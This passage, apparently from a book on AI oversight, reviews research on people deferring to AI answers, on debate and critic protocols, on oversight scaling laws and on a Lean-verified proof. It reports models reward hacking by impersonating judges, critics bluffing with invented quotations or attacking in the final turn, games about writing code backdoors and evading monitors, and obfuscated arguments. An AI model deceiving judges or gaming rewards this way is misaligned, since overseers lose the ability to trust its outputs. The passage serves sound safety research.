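The critique undermines the claim that a normal training process produces such models, but not the finding that evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. The faulty setup may still resemble a situation that becomes common. A reward model that can't see the passage is much like a human rater judging work too difficult for her to assess, and training on her approval would also reward plausibility. The comparison is imperfect because a superhuman system might be able to produce the right answer more easily than a convincing defense of a wrong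 one.

### Errors that people could have caught

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could have judged the answers correctly with more time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Several later experiments also used tasks that participants could have checked themselves.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles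 and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, participants who had the assistant used it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their average confidence in their answers was 77%, compared with 65% for participants without the assistant.

The second experiment imposed a 30-second limit on some participants. They solved fewer puzzles, but the limit did not clearly change how well they distinguished good advice from bad. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without rewards or feedback.

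The share of puzzles that participants solved in the first and third experiments was:

| Group | Without the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

These figures include puzzles where participants had the assistant but didn't consult it. Even with rewards and feedback, participants did 19 percentage points worse when the assistant was wrong than when they had no assistant.

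Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, in which a person accepts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using their own judgement. They distinguish it from using a tool to support one's reasoning, such as doing arithmetic on a calculator. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test answered more accurately when the AI was wrong.

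Following a wrong answer does not prove that someone stopped thinking, though. The assistant ran on ChatGPT, so participants who usually got good answers from ChatGPT had some reason to trust it. Feedback should have corrected that trust, but seven puzzles gave them little time to learn. Shaw and Nave themselves say surrender need not be irrational, since deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best choice.

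Trying harder helped in these experiments because participants who distrusted the assistant's answer could work out the price of the ball themselves. An expert judging a superhuman proof may try just as hard and still miss the error, so paying her more to be accurate would probably help less than it helped these participants.

Readers can also miss errors that are visible on the page. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants an AI's judgement of whether something in a picture and caption was morally acceptable, along with the AI's reasoning. In some cases, the researchers had planted errors of one type in the reasoning. Participants flagged a problem in 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16% of the cases with no planted error, so some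 of their correct flags were probably guesses.

A confident tone reduced the odds that participants would flag an error by about 39%, but did not measurably change how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Missing steps were also the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six AI models. People reviewing an AI's plan are therefore worst at noticing what may be the most common type of error. They would do better to write down what the plan should cover before reading it.

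### Answers that people could not check

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments using questions that many people should have declined to answer. The 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say they didn't know. They had only their memories to check against. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online and an AI model that nearly always got them wrong.

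Without AI, participants in the first two experiments declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with only 6% and 3% when they could ask for AI advice. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of questions participants answered correctly from 28% to 10%, while their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Financial incentives helped somewhat. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and saw a reminder before every question, they declined 8% of the questions with AI available, up from 2%. Without AI, they declined 41%. Participants also declined fewer questions when AI advice appeared on the screen without their asking for it. With no money at stake, they declined 1% of the questions with this advice and 35% without it.

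These figures are weak evidence of how much harm current assistants do, because the researchers picked questions and a model that would produce errors. Several newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments do show that being given an answer can stop people from admitting they don't know. This matters when someone can neither understand nor check an AI's argument, because her main alternative to deferring is declining to act. She could keep that option open by assessing what she knows before she sees the AI's answer.

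Explanations might help people in this position to decide which answers to trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics, but they mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict.

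| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full visible reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments but not for visible reasoning, which helped people recognise right answers without changing how many wrong ones they accepted. Only arguments on both sides clearly did better than the answer alone in both columns, and even that result is uncertain. With 25 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 54.2% and 46.9% about three times in ten.

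Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, most helpful and the answering model's actual reasoning least helpful. When participants found that reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that they understood, which Frank Keil's work had already shown to be unreliable, was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

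### Why visible reasoning might encourage deference

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that showing users a model's reasoning is itself risky, because text that reads like careful thought makes the system seem able to judge and understand. People defer to the system when they also believe it knows more than they do, since they don't defer to everyone who can think. A long history of comparing machines favourably with experts encourages that belief.

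The paper reports no experiment of its own, and the proposal that visible reasoning leads people to defer remains largely untested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause cognitive surrender. Lack and colleagues draw instead on studies of doctors. In one, an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, but experienced physicians were better at resisting that advice.

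They conclude from this that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. That recommendation seems too strong given the results from Palod and colleagues, in which people who saw the reasoning judged more answers correctly than people who saw none. But Lack and colleagues also raise a problem that better AI reasoning would not fix. A model can give a perfectly faithful account of how it reached a wrong answer, and a reader who can't spot the mistake will be no better able to reject the answer.

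### More argument than anyone can check

An AI can also persuade people by telling them more than they have time to check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

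The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and AI shifted it 4.6 points more. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still shifted opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

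The AI's advantage seems to have come from the length and speed of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Six full-length replies add up to nearly 1,800 words, and few people could look up the claims in them during a typical 14-minute conversation.

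In the final experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, so its advantage extended beyond what people said they believed.

None of these tasks had a right answer, so the experiments can't show whether the AI misled anyone. Some participants may have changed their minds because they learned something true and relevant. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, which a company asking for a neutral assessment would not do. Keeping an AI's recommendation short might make it less overwhelming, but it would also leave less room for the evidence a reader needs to check it.

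### Making people more careful without making them reject good advice

Some types of explanation seem to reduce over-reliance. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones. But sources help only people who read them, and Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it.

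People also reject good advice. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants overrode 7% of the right answers they had asked for. In the second, they failed to follow 20%, or 33% with the time limit, though some may have run out of time. In Palod and colleagues' study, people rejected 40% of the right answers when shown only the answer, 32% when shown arguments on both sides, and 25% when shown the model's full reasoning.

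A warning to be careful can therefore backfire if it makes people reject more correct advice along with the wrong advice. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced over-reliance on AI advice without making people better at relying on it when they should. Rewards and feedback worked better in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where participants rejected more of the assistant's wrong answers and followed more of its right ones (92% instead of 88%). But the researchers could give that feedback only because they knew the correct answers.

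Without such feedback, the reviewer of the 100 answers might respond to hidden errors by becoming more suspicious. Suppose she catches 10 more of the 15 wrong answers she had been accepting, but also rejects 20 of the 80 right ones. She now accepts 65 answers, of which 5 are wrong. The error rate among the answers she accepts has fallen from 16% to 8%, but she now rejects a quarter of the right answers. She might accept that trade if the answers are drug doses, but not if they are leads that a research team can easily test.

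## How far debate and criticism help a weaker judge

The reviewer of the 100 answers could ask a second AI system to look for the errors she misses. If it shows her where an answer goes wrong, she may be able to confirm a mistake she would not have found herself. Researchers have built several methods of *scalable oversight* on this idea, meant to help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. The judge can be a person or a less capable AI, and the difference in ability between the judge and the system is the *capability gap*.

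### Judging can be easier than producing

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. Someone who has spent an hour failing to solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, which a person can judge without being able to control the robot's joints. In the paper's analogy, tasks that people can perform correspond to P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and tasks whose results people can judge correspond to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

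Judging an answer is easier than producing it only when the answer contains what the judge needs to check it, as a finished sudoku does. If someone asks where to go on holiday and the answer is "Alaska", nothing in the answer shows whether another destination would be better. Similarly, an executive can't tell from a five-year plan alone whether a better plan exists, and she may also miss a subtle flaw in the plan.

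A critic can point out a flaw, but the criticism may also be wrong, so the judge may need a criticism of the criticism, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed turning this exchange into a contest.

### How a debate works

In a simple version of AI debate, two equally capable systems compete to convince a judge:

1. Each system gives its answer to a question.
2. They take turns making short statements, each going for the weakest step in the other's case.
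3. The exchange narrows until it reaches a claim that the judge can assess directly.
4. The judge rules on that claim, and the ruling decides who wins.

Suppose one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and its opponent recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first system replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the opponent answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can look that up, and she doesn't have to compare the beaches, prices and weather of every possible destination.

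Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a system claims that there are 78,500. It must then give a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, the system splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat this until a single number is left, after about twenty rounds. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that one number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

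Developers would use debate mainly in training, rewarding the system that wins. If honest answers win more often, training should make the system more honest, and it could later answer questions without a debate each time.

### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can in theory go far beyond direct judging. Their judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same program judged proposed answers without a debate, it could settle only questions in NP.

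The proof treats a question as a game between two debaters. Any question in PSPACE can be restated as whether the first debater has a move such that, whatever the reply, there is a next move, and so on, until the final position passes a quick test. The debaters supply the moves and the judge runs the test. The first debater can always win if the answer is yes, and the second can always win if it is no.

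But perfect play may take an enormous amount of computation. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent must know which half contains the miscount, which no computer could work out for very long numbers. The theorem also assumes the judge never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

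Later theory relaxed the first assumption. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side can win with limited computation, but the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check. The judge would not need to read all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that the number can be very small even for complex tasks.

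### Debates with human judges

In most early experiments, the debaters could read a long passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate was usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Short debates did not help judges in 2022, but Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave the judge the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come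 from debaters quoting the hidden passage, which wouldn't help a judge who can see the whole argument but can't follow it.

The comparison with consultancy may also have made debate look more effective than it is. In most studies, researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so it had to defend claims it might never have made on its own. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' errors in the 2023 study happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the adviser about 90% of the time.

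In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on questions people already had strong opinions about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. The advisers and debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and the judges could question them.

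Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half of their participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims in turns of up to 100 words, and neither had hidden evidence. The table gives the share of correct verdicts before and after the debate.

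| Study | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, a single adviser did so little overall because it persuaded judges in both directions. When a judge started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, the judge ended up right 75% of the time. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge kept it only 49% of the time. Debate made judges with mainstream views much less likely to abandon a correct answer. They did so in 9% of their debate sessions, compared with 23% of their sessions with an adviser.

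Debate also made people's confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they listened to only one adviser. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

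The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' study is less impressive than it looks, because people could have gained nearly nine points just by dropping a false belief and guessing between the two answers, which is right 50% of the time. The participants with a single adviser started above 50%, so they could not gain anything that way. After a debate, people were still wrong 42% of the time.

Carro and colleagues found that combining judges' verdicts helped. When they grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate together did not improve the results further. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. An organisation that acted only on those verdicts would need another way to decide the rest.

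### AI critics and AI judges

In training, developers would have to leave most verdicts to a weaker AI, much as they now leave most scoring to reward models. Carro and colleagues found that debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

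Discussion made some groups of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Most of the loss came from groups in which two of the three judges had been given a correct general belief about the topic. Those groups were right 93% of the time before discussion and 82% after. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% among seven judges drawn from different models, which probably share fewer blind spots than copies of one model do.

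A simpler method is to have one critic comment on one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe earlier studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also invented problems. In one 2022 study, larger models were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. As models improve, critics may therefore get no better at finding flaws in their answers.

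Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. For five pairs of models, they compared these verdicts with those the judge gave when the proposer defended its solution unopposed.

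In three of the five judge-critic pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs, where it was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and so had little to add. The judges also did much less checking themselves once they had a critique. They treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise, deferring to it when they should have verified it.

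Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Still, before relying on an AI critic, an organisation could run the same two checks, testing whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so the method takes fairly little work.

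### Training systems to win debates

Training may make a critic less helpful to an ordinary judge because it rewards the critic for winning. The first results were modest but encouraging, with judges becoming four percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution and rewarded the model when it rated the answer correct. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to add remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training, these appeared in about 90% of its solutions.

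In the other version, the same model also played a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. It then stayed near that peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because, on a task with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had started to fall and so couldn't stop training in time.

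This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that people have a similar weakness. But a word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining subtle errors, which are the ones a weak judge most needs explained.

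When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic learned to bluff by making up quotations from the solution and accusing the proposer of misreading the question. Letting the proposer reply recovered most of the lost accuracy, although its replies also became more aggressive. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was on. It learned only slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions accurately.

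*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports a starker example, in which the critic learned to say at first that a solution seemed correct and then condemn it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Yet the solutions kept improving, apparently because better ones still had a better chance of being accepted. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that debate can be good for training a model even when the transcript is a poor source of information for readers.

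The critic may not need training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a test that took less compute than training, in which researchers generated many solutions and critiques and picked those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually led to more accurate solutions, but picking the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain. The test used only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

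All of these training experiments used problems with known answers, because researchers need those answers to measure accuracy. A judge of a policy or a research plan has less to check arguments against, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in such cases.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest critic may be unable to find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes this problem in debates they held between people on physics questions around 2020. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments*.

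Suppose a number with 600 digits is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the two factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that range into ten more, and the honest debater has to guess again. The narrowing procedure that exposed the miscount below one million therefore can't reliably find the error here.

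In this example, the judge might notice that one side has a short proof and the other is hiding behind a hard problem. In the physics debates, she couldn't rely on this contrast because honest arguments were also long and dependent on every step. In one debate, the debaters used about 30 claims to lay out less than half of an honest argument. On many of the final claims, the judge had to be at least 99% confident to favour the right side, which Barnes and Christiano think is unreasonable to ask of a person.

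An honest debater may know the answer and still be unable to defend it. An expert's confidence often comes from concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. To justify her answer step by step, she may have to give an argument quite unlike her own reasoning, and her expertise may not help her find errors in such an argument. This problem is likely to get worse the more a system depends on concepts its judge hasn't learned.

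Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if the debaters can search it thoroughly or if it would take many flaws to ruin it. Suppose a judge checks 20 random steps of a 1,000-step argument. If a single flawed step ruins the argument, she has a 2% chance of finding that step. If it takes 200 flawed steps to ruin the argument, and it has that many, she has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either sort of argument.

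### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by no longer asking the honest critic to find the flaw. Their debate has two unequal roles:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
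4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It earns points if it is right, and more points for larger errors. To score, it therefore needs information about the claim that the estimator doesn't have.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, the next estimate is off by about one point. The prover gains almost nothing because it doesn't know where the flaw is either, whereas in an ordinary debate that shared ignorance protected the dishonest side.

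An honest prover can lose under these rules, though, because an estimator can cast doubt on a correct argument by giving every step a slightly low probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that if each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for a fixed number ρ.

One example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Its ρ is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. For an argument with 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100, because if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two ever fail together, the argument is certain to fail. This kind of debate therefore works well for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, but poorly for long chains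 of deduction.

When an honest prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the debate offers no way to tell an honest but unstable argument from an obfuscated one. The judge will therefore be unable to reach some true and important conclusions.

The theorem also requires the honest prover to be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up, and it assumes the final human judgement is correct. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and each extra claim per round multiplies the proven limit on that computation by at least eight, so a round can contain only a few claims. The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks quickly. With ρ at 4 and ten levels of argument, it is about one four-millionth of the maximum reward from the final round alone, so ordinary training noise could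 easily obscure it.

An earlier preprint of the proof defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

Even a perfect debate method would be only part of a case for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what else developers would need: good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviours. Even with all of these, the sketch covers only low-stakes uses.

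### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much stronger a system can be than its overseer before the overseer usually fails. They used Elo ratings, which are used to compare chess players. An overseer rated below its opponent by some gap has a 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)) chance of winning. That chance is 50% with no gap, 36% with a gap of 100 points, 24% with 200, 9% with 400 and 1% with 800.

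These ratings measure skill at a particular game. A model that is 400 points stronger in general may have a smaller or larger advantage at a given task, so Engels and colleagues also estimated how skill at each game depends on general ability. They expected skill to rise with general ability only within a middle range. Below that range, a player can't play at all, and above it, extra ability makes no difference, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. They found this pattern when language models wrote programs to play a simple counting game.

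They then had models oversee one another in four games:

- In Debate, the overseer judges which of two debaters is right.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained no advantage over the judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mostly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

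For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate from fitted curves, rather than from trials at that gap, that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it helps the overseer more.

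### Chains of overseers

The estimates already assume *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the system that people want to use. Each overseer is only slightly weaker than the model it oversees, but oversight has to succeed at every step.

For example, suppose a game favours the overseer by 300 points when both sides are equally able, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. If the target is 400 points stronger in general, a single overseer is 100 points behind and succeeds 36% of the time. With one model halfway between them, the overseer at each of the two links is 100 points ahead and succeeds 64% of the time, so both links succeed 41% of the time. Four links would be worse than one, at 33%, because the extra chances to fail outweigh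 the smaller gaps. If the game gave the overseer no advantage, even two links would reduce the chance of success, from 9% to 6%.

A stronger target makes the best chain longer and less reliable. If the gap in this example doubles to 800 points, a single overseer succeeds 5% of the time, and the best chain, now four links long, succeeds 17% of the time, down from 41%. Where attackers gain more from ability than overseers do, as in Backdoor Code, each new link is also harder than the last.

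These calculations treat the links as independent, so a real chain could do better or worse than they predict. Models from one company may share a weakness that a stronger system can exploit at every link. The games are also simple, and the researchers told the models to misbehave, so the models' tactics may differ from those of a system with its own reasons to deceive. General ability here means a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer, so it partly measures how well a model pleases people.

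The estimates for the four games leave out the upper flat part of the curve, where extra ability stops helping. An overseer who has reached it can compete with even the strongest opponent. The judge of the prime-counting debate is in that position when she tests the last number, because no opponent can make a composite number pass a correct test. The judge of a five-year plan has no such test, and a stronger system may keep finding better ways to persuade her.

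## Machine-checked proofs that people have not understood

Mathematicians have a test that a weak judge can apply to an author of any ability. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and he published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. Lean is a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

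The zeta function takes complex numbers as input and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that, apart from "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at numbers whose real part is 1/2. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays close to its expected value.

Nobody can yet explain the whole proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code has no comments and contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and that Alpöge admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge first said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take a specialist reading 150 pages a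 week nearly eight years.

### How a proof assistant works

Referees spent years on the mathematician Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, but could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then turned to proof assistants. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a check takes far too many steps to do by hand.

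Lean keeps a theorem's statement separate from its proof. The statement is code that expresses a claim, such as that there are infinitely many primes, and it can be valid code even if the claim is false. The proof is further code meant to establish the claim.

Authors usually write a short script that calls *tactics*, which are programs that look for logical steps. Lean expands the script into a complete proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that proof against fixed rules. The kernel rejects any invalid step, whether it comes from a faulty tactic or from a confused or dishonest author.

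Human readers are more likely to make mistakes as a proof gets longer, but a computer mostly just takes longer to check it. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can also rerun Lean on Alpöge's code, whereas Peggy's answers about the coloured balls could convince only Victor.

### Four questions to ask

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to interpret such a check in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He was writing about 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, many of them with Lean code. He suggested asking four questions about any such code, especially if an AI wrote it:

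1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary mathematical language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

The Lean and Mathlib communities organised their certification of Alpöge's proof around these questions.

### Getting the statement right

Buzzard gives the example of a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is false. The theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

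Lean would never accept a proof of that version, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone had accidentally limited *n* to multiples of 4, Lean would have accepted an argument that Fermat found in the seventeenth century.

People wrote the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory have since vetted it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. A number theorist can read the statement in a minute but also has to check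 or trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

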